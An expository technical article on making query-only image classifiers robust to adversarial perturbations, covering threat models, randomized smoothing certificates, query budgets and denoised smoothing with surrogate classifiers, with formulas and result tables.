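# Defending machine-learning models through queries alone: input denoising, zeroth-order training and certified robustness

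## Defending a model that can only be queried

Black-box defence means making a machine-learning model harder to fool when the defender can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The defender does not see the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training), its architecture, or its gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as an input or parameter changes. Many models are offered to users this way. For example, a company that sells image recognition over the internet returns labels for its customers' pictures and keeps the network on its own servers.

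Most methods for making a model robust change the model itself, which a customer who can only query it cannot do. The customer can instead put a second network, called a denoiser, in front of the model to clean each input. The customer owns the denoiser and can train it freely, but it is hard to train well without access to the model's internals. It is also hard to prove that the denoiser and model together are robust.

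### Small changes that flip the answer

The best-known example of the weakness comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered every pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person. A small change chosen to produce a wrong answer is called an adversarial perturbation.

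The gradient of the loss J, which measures how wrong the model is on input x with true label y, gave the direction of each step. The perturbation is $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, so each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the size of the effect with a linear model. If the input has n numbers and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every number by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. Because n is large for an image, this shift can be large even when ε is small. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

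A precise claim about defence requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. The usual one here lets the attacker add any perturbation δ whose Euclidean (l2) length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, stays within some radius, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 values, and shifting all of them by one step of 1/255 gives an l2 length of about 2.0. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for the shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. On 1,000 images of that size from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they succeeded every time, with an average length of 0.32 when any wrong label counted as success. On the much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the average ranged from 0.17 for the easiest wrong label to 0.51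 for the hardest.

These figures give a scale for judging defences. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which first used a denoiser to give a fixed, pretrained classifier provable robustness, reports results at radii from 0.25 to 1.5. A guarantee at 0.25 is therefore useful, though the average attack on ImageNet uses a larger perturbation.

### The attacker's access and the defender's

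In most of the security literature, "black-box" describes the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. New research still uses the term this way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) both defend against black-box attackers who query a model repeatedly and read the scores it returns.

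Keeping a model closed does not make it safe from adversarial examples. NIST lists several ways to build them from labels or confidence scores alone. An attacker can estimate gradients by comparing the model's outputs on nearby inputs, or can build an example on a different, open model and use it against the closed one.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, extend the query-only restriction to the defender, while the attacker may know any amount about the model. "Black-box defence" is used in that sense here, and the term does not specify how much each query returns.

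| What the defender has | What the defender can do with it | Who is typically in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | Retrain the model, or train a denoiser through it with exact gradients | The provider |
| A score for every class | Measure how a small change in the input shifts the answer, and estimate gradients from that | A customer whose service returns confidences; a hospital whose sealed model displays probabilities |
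| The top label only | Count how often each label comes back; most small changes leave the label as it was, so gradient estimates are much harder | A customer whose service returns a single tag |
| A surrogate classifier, in addition to queries | Compute exact gradients, but of a different model | Anyone who can find or train a similar open model |

The hospital is the hardest case in the table. Suppose it has bought a diagnostic network from a supplier and cannot see inside it. It may have no good surrogate either. Salman and colleagues train their black-box denoisers on surrogates, which works when the task is familiar and has plenty of public models. Zhang and colleagues object that this still requires knowing the model's type and purpose, and that someone without medical expertise would struggle to pick a suitable surrogate for a medical system. They also point out that copying the closed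 model through queries, though possible in principle, takes a very large number of queries even for recognising handwritten digits.

A defender also needs images to train a denoiser, but they can be unlabelled and need not come from the model's original training set. The defender adds noise to a clean image and penalises the denoiser for the difference between its output and the original. Salman and colleagues also use a stability loss, which penalises the denoiser when the classifier's answer on the denoised image differs from its answer on the clean one. The classifier's answer on the clean image serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate anything. The hospital's own archive of scans might be enough for both losses. A customer with a handful of pictures and no related public dataset is in a much worse position, whatever the service returns.

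### The defensive operation

Zhang and colleagues formulate the problem as constructing a defensive operation R for a black-box model f, using only input-output queries to f, so that the resulting model R(f) resists adversarial attacks. They consider two kinds of operation.

One defense is retraining, and its standard form is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the method requires changing the model's parameters, which a user who can only submit inputs cannot do. Even perfect gradient estimates would not help, because the user still could not change f.

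The other kind puts a component in front of the model. With a denoiser D whose parameters are θ, the robustified model is

$$R(f)(x) = f(D_\theta(x)).$$

The defender leaves f unchanged and gives it images of the kind it already accepts. All the trainable parameters, θ, are in the denoiser D. By the chain rule, the effect of θ on f's output is the effect of θ on the cleaned image multiplied by the effect of the cleaned image on f's output. The defender can compute the first factor exactly because the denoiser is open. The second factor depends on the closed model, so the defender estimates it from differences between f's outputs, using zeroth-order optimisation.

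The denoiser protects only the inputs that pass through it. A customer who puts one in front of a vision service protects their own pipeline, for example against users who upload doctored pictures, but does not protect the provider's other customers.

### Defences that have survived attack and defences with a proof

The evidence for an empirical defence is that known attacks fail against it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the model's prediction on a given input. Adversarial training is an empirical defence that has resisted later attacks comparatively well, but many other empirical defences have been broken, including some that closely resemble a denoiser placed in front of a classifier.

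Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that an ordinary denoiser leaves a little adversarial noise, which the classifier amplifies layer by layer into a wrong answer. They therefore trained their denoiser to minimise the difference between the classifier's outputs on the clean image and on the denoised one. This objective is similar to the stability loss. Their denoiser won first place in a defence competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

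Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, with no pixel value moving by more than 4/255. Their attack could also force a wrong label of their choice every time. A denoiser followed by a classifier is a longer network, so an attacker who knows both parts can compute gradients through the whole network and use a standard attack. In the same note they broke Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. The replacement step has no usable gradient, so they applied a known method that substitutes an approximation for such steps, and accuracy again fell to 0%.

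Part of the problem was the testing. Liao and colleagues had measured "white-box" security against an attacker who knew the classifier but didn't know that a denoiser stood in front of it. Athalye and Carlini call security against such an attacker "not useful", since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They also report that schemes which fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones, so a defender cannot rely much on keeping the denoiser secret.

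A defence can also mislead by hiding the gradient without removing the weakness. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, trained a network so that the values entering its final layer became roughly a hundred times larger. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradients of the output then rounded to zero, and existing attacks stalled. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 0.5% on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner attacked the values before the final layer, where the gradient was still intact, and succeeded 100% of the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference, all claimed to be secure against white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on obscured gradients.

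This record is the main reason to want a proof, but requiring one considerably narrows the options for a defender who can only query the model. One family of certified methods verifies a trained network by computing which outputs are possible for all inputs near a given one. That calculation uses the network's layers and weights, so it can't be done through queries alone. Randomized smoothing works without that access. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the class the model predicts most often. The certificate is computed from the vote counts alone, so this step needs only the model's predicted labels.

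Smoothing also changes what the denoiser must remove. Liao and colleagues used theirs to remove the attacker's perturbation, which the attacker could adapt at will. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser removes Gaussian noise that the defender added, so its distribution is known in advance. If the denoiser works badly, the votes split among more classes and the certified radius shrinks or disappears, but any certified radius still holds against an attacker who knows every detail of the denoiser.

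### Who needs a query-only defence

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. The first is that an owner may keep model details confidential, because someone who has them can sometimes reconstruct training data. This explains owners' reluctance, but secrecy protects the data only partly, since NIST describes attacks that recover information about training data through queries alone. More importantly, confidentiality matters only when the owner and the defender are different people, because an owner can retrain a secret model without showing it to anyone.

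The second reason is the computation that retraining requires. Zhang and colleagues mention the large number of pretrained models in medicine, built on hundreds of brain-imaging datasets, and argue that robustly retraining all of them is impractical. That may well be true, but training a denoiser from queries is also slow. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, one pass through the training data took about 29 minutes with their query-based method, compared with about one minute for denoised smoothing with gradients. Their schedule of 600 passes comes to roughly 12 days on a single graphics processor, and it fits the denoiser to one model. They give no comparable time for adversarial retraining, so the saving is unproven. The argument is much stronger for a denoiser that can be trained once and reused across many models.

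A provider with full access therefore has little use for a query-only method. Salman and colleagues suggest that a provider might prefer a denoiser to retraining because it avoids maintaining and validating two versions of the same service. But a provider with full access can train the denoiser with exact gradients, and the result is still less robust than a retrained classifier. In their 2020 results on ImageNet, at an l2 radius of 0.5, a classifier retrained on noisy images was provably correct on 52% of test images. An unchanged classifier reached 33% with a denoiser trained through its own gradients, 31% with one trained on surrogates, and 4% with no denoiser.

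The customer and the hospital cannot get the 52%. Their realistic alternative is the 4%, and even an imperfect denoiser is a large gain over that.

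## How counting votes under noise certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing has a classifier label many noisy copies of the input, counts each label as a vote, and predicts the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input before this prediction can change. Denoised smoothing uses their theorem unchanged.

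Let h be the base classifier, the one that casts the votes. For a customer with a closed model f and a denoiser D, that is h(x) = f(D(x)). The smoothed classifier g returns the class that h is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[h(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Every pixel value receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. The defender fixes σ in advance and uses it for every input, because the proof below does not cover noise levels that vary with the input.

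If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. When δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds of copies overlap almost completely, so the vote shares can't change by much. This holds even if h is so erratic that a tiny change flips its answer on a single image.

### The certified radius

Write $p_A$ for the probability that h gives a noisy copy of x the most common class, $c_A$, and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that g still returns $c_A$ at x + δ if the l2 length of δ is below a certified radius R. The formula for this radius is

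$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1. Nobody can compute $p_A$ or $p_B$ exactly for a neural network, but the theorem still holds if the defender uses a lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for $p_B$.

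Most work uses a simpler form. If $c_A$ has probability $p_A$, no other class can have more than $1 - p_A$, and putting that in for $p_B$ gives

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The simple formula gives a smaller radius than the full one when the losing votes are spread over several classes. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.80 and $p_B$ = 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.31 and the simple one 0.21. Cohen and colleagues observed that the losing votes more often fall on a single class, so the difference is usually small.

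The simple form also gives the share of votes needed for a given radius. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 requires 84% of the votes, 0.5 requires 97.7%, and 0.75 requires 99.9%. Doubling σ lowers the requirement for a radius of 0.5 to 84%, but h must then recognise images under twice as much noise. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with classifiers trained on noisy images. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 77% of test images and certifiably right on 42% at radius 0.5, but on none at radius 1.0. At σ = 1.0, it was right on 47% and certifiably right on 22% at radius 1.0.

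### Why the worst case is a half-space

The defender knows only that h returns $c_A$ on at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of x. For a given perturbation δ, the proof considers the classifier that fits this description but returns $c_A$ least often on noisy copies of x + δ. If $c_A$ still has a majority on those copies under this worst-case classifier, it also has one under h.

Finding this worst case means comparing two probability densities at each point z: $\mu_X$, for noisy copies of x, and $\mu_Y$, for noisy copies of x + δ. Because both are Gaussian with the same σ, their ratio is

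$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T} z}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. In the worst case, the region where h returns $c_A$ has probability $p_A$ under $\mu_X$ and as little as possible under $\mu_Y$. It therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratio, which lie furthest back against δ. Exchanging any of them for other points of equal probability under $\mu_X$ would raise the probability under $\mu_Y$. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart. Here it shows that the worst region is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

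An image may have 150,000 dimensions, but only one of them now matters. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, so a half-space with probability $p_A$ has its boundary at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from x. Moving from x to x + δ brings the centre of the cloud closer to that boundary by $\|\delta\|$. The share of votes that $c_A$ keeps is then

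$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, with σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.84, the boundary is 0.25 away. A perturbation of length 0.1 cuts the worst-case share to 73%, and one of length 0.25 cuts it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

To derive the full formula, we apply the same argument to the runner-up. In the worst case, the runner-up's region is a half-space on the far side of x, and its share grows to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Setting the two shares equal and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives R.

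Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that the vote shares alone can guarantee. Any perturbation longer than R would change the smoothed prediction of some base classifier with exactly these vote shares. Earlier proofs, based on differential privacy and on information theory, had given smaller radii for the same votes. To certify a larger radius, a defender who knows only $p_A$ and $p_B$ therefore has to improve the votes.

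The actual smoothed classifier can be far more robust than its certificate guarantees, since h is rarely the worst case. Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional example in which g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The losing class occupies an interval around that point and takes just under half the votes there. Its share falls in either direction, but one cannot tell this from the vote shares at that point alone.

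### From votes to a guarantee

The defender has to estimate $p_A$ by querying h on noisy copies of the input and counting the answers. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for predicting a class and another for certifying it.

To predict, the defender queries the model on n noisy copies of the input and compares the two classes with the most votes. If the two were equally likely, their votes would split like tosses of a fair coin. The defender returns the leader only if a two-sided test rejects this hypothesis at level α, and otherwise abstains. The probability of returning any class other than g(x) is then at most α. With 100 votes shared between two classes and α = 0.001, the split has to be at least 67 to 33. The leader does not need a majority of all the votes. At the same α, a class with 30 votes passes the test if no other class has more than 5.

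Certifying takes two separate batches of queries:

1. Query $n_0$ noisy copies, typically 100, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Query n new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

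The second batch is necessary because a class can win the first partly by luck, and reusing the same votes to bound its probability would count that luck as evidence. If the first batch picks the wrong class, the second will normally put that class's probability below one half. The defender then abstains, which wastes the queries but avoids a false certificate. The simplified pseudocode in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one batch for both steps, so Cohen and colleagues' proof of the failure probability does not cover it. Most current work keeps the two batches, including *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which protects perceptual hashes (short fingerprints used to recognise known images) without retraining.

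The usual lower bound on p is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the candidate gets k of n votes, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more votes is α. For any smaller p, that probability is below α.

The failure probability α bounds the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the certified radius too large, regardless of the attacker's skill. At α = 0.001, this would happen in at most one certification in a thousand, on average. Making α much smaller reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.25, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 0.95 to 0.91.

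The vote share must also be calculated over all noisy copies, because the half-space proof relies on that share. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examined the released image code of AuditVotes, a smoothing defence that discards low-confidence votes. The code divides by the number of votes it kept. Suppose 600 of 1,000 votes survive the filter and 590 of them agree. Dividing by 600 gives 98%, which at σ = 0.25 would suggest a radius of 0.53 before any allowance for sampling error. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct share, 59%, and a radius of 0.06. A customer whose service sometimes returns no label has the same problem, and should count each missing label as a vote against the candidate.

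### A worked example

If a label's true probability is p, the chance that all n noisy copies get that label is $p^n$. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound on p of $\alpha^{1/n}$. With σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 100 unanimous votes, the bound is $0.001^{1/100}$ = 0.933, and the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.933) ≈ 0.38. The table also includes the case in which 90% of the copies get the same label.

| Noisy copies counted | Lower bound, unanimous votes | Radius | Lower bound, 90% of votes | Radius |
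|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.775 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 0.867 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 0.897 | 0.32 |

When the votes are unanimous, the number of queries limits the radius, because no finite count can prove that p equals 1. The limit grows slowly, by a factor of only about 2.5 for a thousand times as many queries. This limit is why published curves of certified accuracy drop to zero at a certain radius instead of fading out, and why Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.25 classifier had no certified images at radius 1.0.

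When 10% of the votes go to other classes, the classifier, rather than the number of queries, limits the certified radius. Even infinitely many queries would give a radius of only 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.32, so beyond about 1,000 copies the defender gains more from a better denoiser than from more queries. If the votes are more evenly split, the defender may not be able to certify the prediction at all. With 60 votes out of 100, the lower bound falls below one half and the defender abstains, since certification at this α requires at least 66 votes. With 600 out of 1,000, the defender can certify the prediction, but only within a radius of 0.03.

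### Queries to predict and queries to certify

Predicting takes much less computation than certifying because it only has to establish which class is ahead. Certifying a large radius requires showing that $p_A$ is very close to 1. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 noisy copies, and 0.15 seconds to predict with 100.

Predicting with 100 copies instead of 10,000 loses little accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the share of correct predictions was 65% with 100 copies, 68% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000. Abstentions fell from 12% to 4% to 1%, and most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images the smoothed classifier got wrong anyway.

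A customer of a paid service is billed for every noisy copy. If each request costs a tenth of a cent, a prediction with 100 copies costs 10 cents and a certificate with 100,000 copies costs 100 dollars. Salman and colleagues used only 100 copies per image when they certified commercial vision services, citing their budget. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and their noise level of 0.25, no certified radius could exceed 0.38, however well the denoiser worked.

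A customer can reserve certification, which takes more queries than prediction, for testing. Certifying a few hundred sample images before deployment gives an estimate of how often predictions will be both correct and robust, and daily use then needs only the prediction procedure. But that estimate doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular image that arrives later. For that guarantee, the customer has to certify the image as received, possibly after an attacker has altered it. The certificate is still useful in that case because distance is symmetric. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker moved it by less than 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball and has the same smoothed label.

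Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the top two classes nearly tie. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, so the attacker cannot force a wrong label this way, but the customer, who sees only a sample of votes, will often abstain.

### Why the denoiser's training does not affect the proof

The theorem depends on the base classifier only through its vote shares. It holds for any function from images to labels, including a random one, so a denoiser may draw random numbers of its own. The proof and the estimate of $p_A$ use only top labels, so a customer whose service returns a single label can certify predictions as rigorously as the provider can.

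Since h can be any function, it can be a denoiser followed by a closed model. The certificate is valid whether the defender trained the denoiser with exact gradients, on surrogates, or through noisy estimates from queries, and even if the code had a bug. Cohen and colleagues write that the theorem "holds regardless of how the base classifier f is trained." Training does affect how often the noisy copies agree, and therefore how large the radius is and how often the label is right.

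A large certified radius alone shows nothing about a denoiser's quality. Suppose D ignores its input and always outputs the same photograph of a cat. The closed model then returns "cat" every time, and 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.95 around any image. Each certificate is true, since no perturbation can change the prediction, but the prediction is useless. Certified accuracy is therefore the figure to compare between denoisers, because it counts only test images whose certified label is also correct.

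The proof requires the defender to count votes from the system in use, because counting a surrogate's answers would certify only the surrogate. The defender must also add the noise before the denoiser. Noise added to the denoiser's output would certify the prediction against small changes to the cleaned image, but the attacker changes the original. If the provider updates the model, the old counts apply only to the previous system.

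### Why an ordinary classifier gets almost no radius

The theorem applies to any classifier, so a customer could validly smooth the closed model without a denoiser. But the radii would mostly be zero, because the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. The length of a Gaussian noise vector is close to σ times the square root of the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at σ = 0.25 the noise has a length of about 97, roughly a hundred times the largest radius in the table above. A model trained on clean photographs classifies such noisy copies inconsistently, so its votes are spread across many classes.

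Salman and colleagues measured the result on classifiers with no denoiser in front. On CIFAR-10, the best smoothed classifier at radius 0.25 was right on 10% of test images before any attack, no better than guessing among ten classes. Certified accuracy was 7% at that radius, 3% at radius 0.5 and zero from 0.75 upwards. On ImageNet, the classifier with 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was right on only 12% of images before any attack. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sharp loss for cleanly trained classifiers on both datasets.

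Lowering σ makes noisy inputs easier to classify, but it also limits the radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.05, a classifier trained on clean data might vote consistently, but even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.19. A useful radius requires stronger noise, and a defender who can only query the model needs the denoiser to keep it accurate under that noise.

### Getting by with fewer queries

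Since 2024, several groups have tried to reduce the 100,000 queries needed per certificate. Some of their methods work for a customer who sees only labels, while others require access that the customer lacks.

The simplest saving is to accept a slightly smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using ten to a hundred times fewer samples commonly costs about 20% of the radius, at the same confidence. The follow-up by Seferis and colleagues in 2025 gives a rule for the average fraction of the ideal radius that survives with n samples:

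$$1 - \frac{1.64\, z_\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad z_\alpha = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha/2).$$

At α = 0.001 this is about 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The rule was tested on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images. A second model labeled each reply harmful or harmless so that the votes could be counted. With 100 samples, the radius was about half what it was with 10,000. The rule relies on a normal approximation, and its estimates are too high when votes are nearly unanimous. In the worked example, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 cuts the unanimous radius by 35%, but the 90% radius by only about 12%. Using fewer copies therefore reduces the largest radii by the greatest proportion.

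Seferis and colleagues also ran the noisy copies in parallel. On four A100 graphics processors, about 50 copies took roughly 1.6 seconds, no longer than a single copy, and 100 took 2.8 seconds. This saves time both for someone who owns the hardware and for a customer who pays per request, but the customer still pays for every copy.

Stopping early is often better than choosing a small n in advance. A defender who wants to know only whether an image is robust at radius 0.5 may have a clear answer after a few hundred votes. But with the standard bound, the defender can't check the count and draw more samples if it falls short, because the first test has already used up the failure probability α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solved this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously after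 every vote.

One of his constructions uses imaginary bets. For each possible value p of the vote probability, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if p were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most one in a thousand. So once the gambler's money passes 1,000, the defender can rule out that value of p at α = 0.001, no matter when the betting stops. On CIFAR-10, this method decided robustness at radius 0.5 after 531 votes on average. An earlier adaptive scheme, which tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn and divides α among them, needed 1,976. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. The method needs only labels and keeps the guarantee, so it suits a query-only defender well.

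Better statistics can also certify a slightly larger radius from the same votes. The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative because a count of n votes can take only n + 1 values. Voráček removes this slack by adding a random draw to the calculation. With 100 unanimous votes at σ = 0.25, a mid-range draw raises the radius from 0.375 to 0.388. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead tightens the bounds on several classes at once, which helps when the losing votes are spread across classes and the full formula is worth using. On ImageNet with 10,000 samples, it produced less conservative certificates without extra queries.

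Other methods predict the outcome of the vote instead of running most of it. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained a network to predict the vote counts from the clean image, which made certification nearly 600 times faster. But the network can overestimate the counts, and a radius computed from an overestimate is not guaranteed. Most customers also could not collect the training data, because 100,000 noisy copies of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images require five billion queries.

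Lin and colleagues avoid most noisy queries by calculating approximately how noise spreads through the network, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They draw their votes from this approximation instead of from the classifier, so the certificate's reliability depends on the approximation's accuracy. The calculation also needs the network's derivatives and the weights of its last layer, which a customer who can only query the model does not have.

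## Denoised smoothing with substitute classifiers and commercial vision services

Salman and colleagues designed denoised smoothing for defenders who cannot retrain the classifier on noisy images. The defender cleans each noisy copy of the input with a denoiser before sending it to the classifier, then counts the votes and computes the certified radius as usual.

### What the denoiser removes

The denoiser learns to remove the defender's Gaussian noise, not the attacker's much smaller perturbation, so it may well pass the perturbation on to the classifier. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about a third of one 8-bit step. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes each value nearly 200 times as much.

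The defence can work anyway, because the cleaned copies all differ slightly and the perturbation has to make the classifier mislabel enough of them to change the vote.

### Two ways to score a denoiser

Training starts with clean images and a fixed noise level σ. The simpler of the two losses is the mean squared error between the cleaned image and the original:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon}\,\big\|D_\theta(x+\varepsilon) - x\big\|_2^2, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

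Computing this loss requires only images, not the classifier, so a denoiser trained with it suits any closed model that takes similar images.

The weakness of this loss is that it favors blurry outputs. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the output with the lowest expected error is their average. If a noisy patch could be either fur or dry grass, that average is a smooth patch somewhere in between. The blur may not bother a person, but it removes texture that a classifier trained on sharp photographs may depend on. The loss also weights an error in the background the same as an equal error on the animal's face.

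The stability loss measures what the classifier makes of the result:

$$L_{\text{Stab}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon}\;\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(D_\theta(x+\varepsilon)),\, f(x)\big).$$

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for the clean image, and F returns the classifier's probabilities for all classes. The cross-entropy $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that F gives to that label. Suppose the classifier labels the clean image "elephant". If it gives "elephant" a probability of 0.9 after noise and denoising, the loss is 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3. A blurred background doesn't increase this loss unless it lowers the probability of "elephant".

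Salman and colleagues tried each loss alone and a hybrid, in which they trained the denoiser on mean squared error and then fine-tuned it on the stability loss.

The stability loss is harder to use on a closed model, because lowering it requires gradients. Write z for the cleaned image $D_\theta(x+\varepsilon)$. For one noisy image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the denoiser's parameters is

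$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{CE}} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{T} \nabla_z\, \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(z), f(x)\big).$$

The defender can compute only the first factor, which belongs to the denoiser. The second factor measures how a small change in each value of z affects the classifier's loss. For a 224-by-224 colour image, it contains 150,528 numbers. Computing them exactly requires working backwards through the classifier's layers, and a service that returns only a label such as "elephant" doesn't provide them.

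### Borrowing gradients from an open model

Salman and colleagues get the missing factor from a surrogate classifier, S. The stability loss then compares S's output on the denoised image with its output on the clean one. After training, the defender discards S and puts the denoiser in front of the closed model. Training requires no queries to the closed model, which matters when each query costs money.

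The surrogate can use different labels from the closed model because the loss never compares the two models. It indicates which details matter for recognition. A network that tells dog breeds apart probably depends on many of the same edges and textures as a service that tags pets. Attackers rely on a similar overlap when they transfer adversarial examples from open models to closed ones.

The transfer can also fail because the stability loss does not require the cleaned image to look natural. The denoiser may learn to add faint patterns that push S towards the right label, and a different classifier may not respond to them. Training the denoiser with mean squared error first should limit this, because fine-tuning then starts from images close to real ones. Using several surrogates should also help, because a pattern then has to work on all of them. The code that Salman and colleagues released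 includes a script for this.

### How much the denoiser recovers

The test classifiers were a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, both trained on clean images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at each l2 radius. "Surrogate" means that Salman and colleagues treated the classifier as a black box, and "own gradients" means that they trained the denoiser with access to the classifier.

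| Dataset and denoiser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, none | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, surrogate | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet, own gradients | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, surrogate | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, own gradients | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |

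For comparison, a classifier retrained on noisy images reached 52% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 59% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25. At those radii, the surrogate-trained denoiser raised the ImageNet figure from 4% with no denoiser to 31%, closing a little over half of the gap to retraining, and the CIFAR-10 figure from 7% to 45%, closing nearly three quarters of it.

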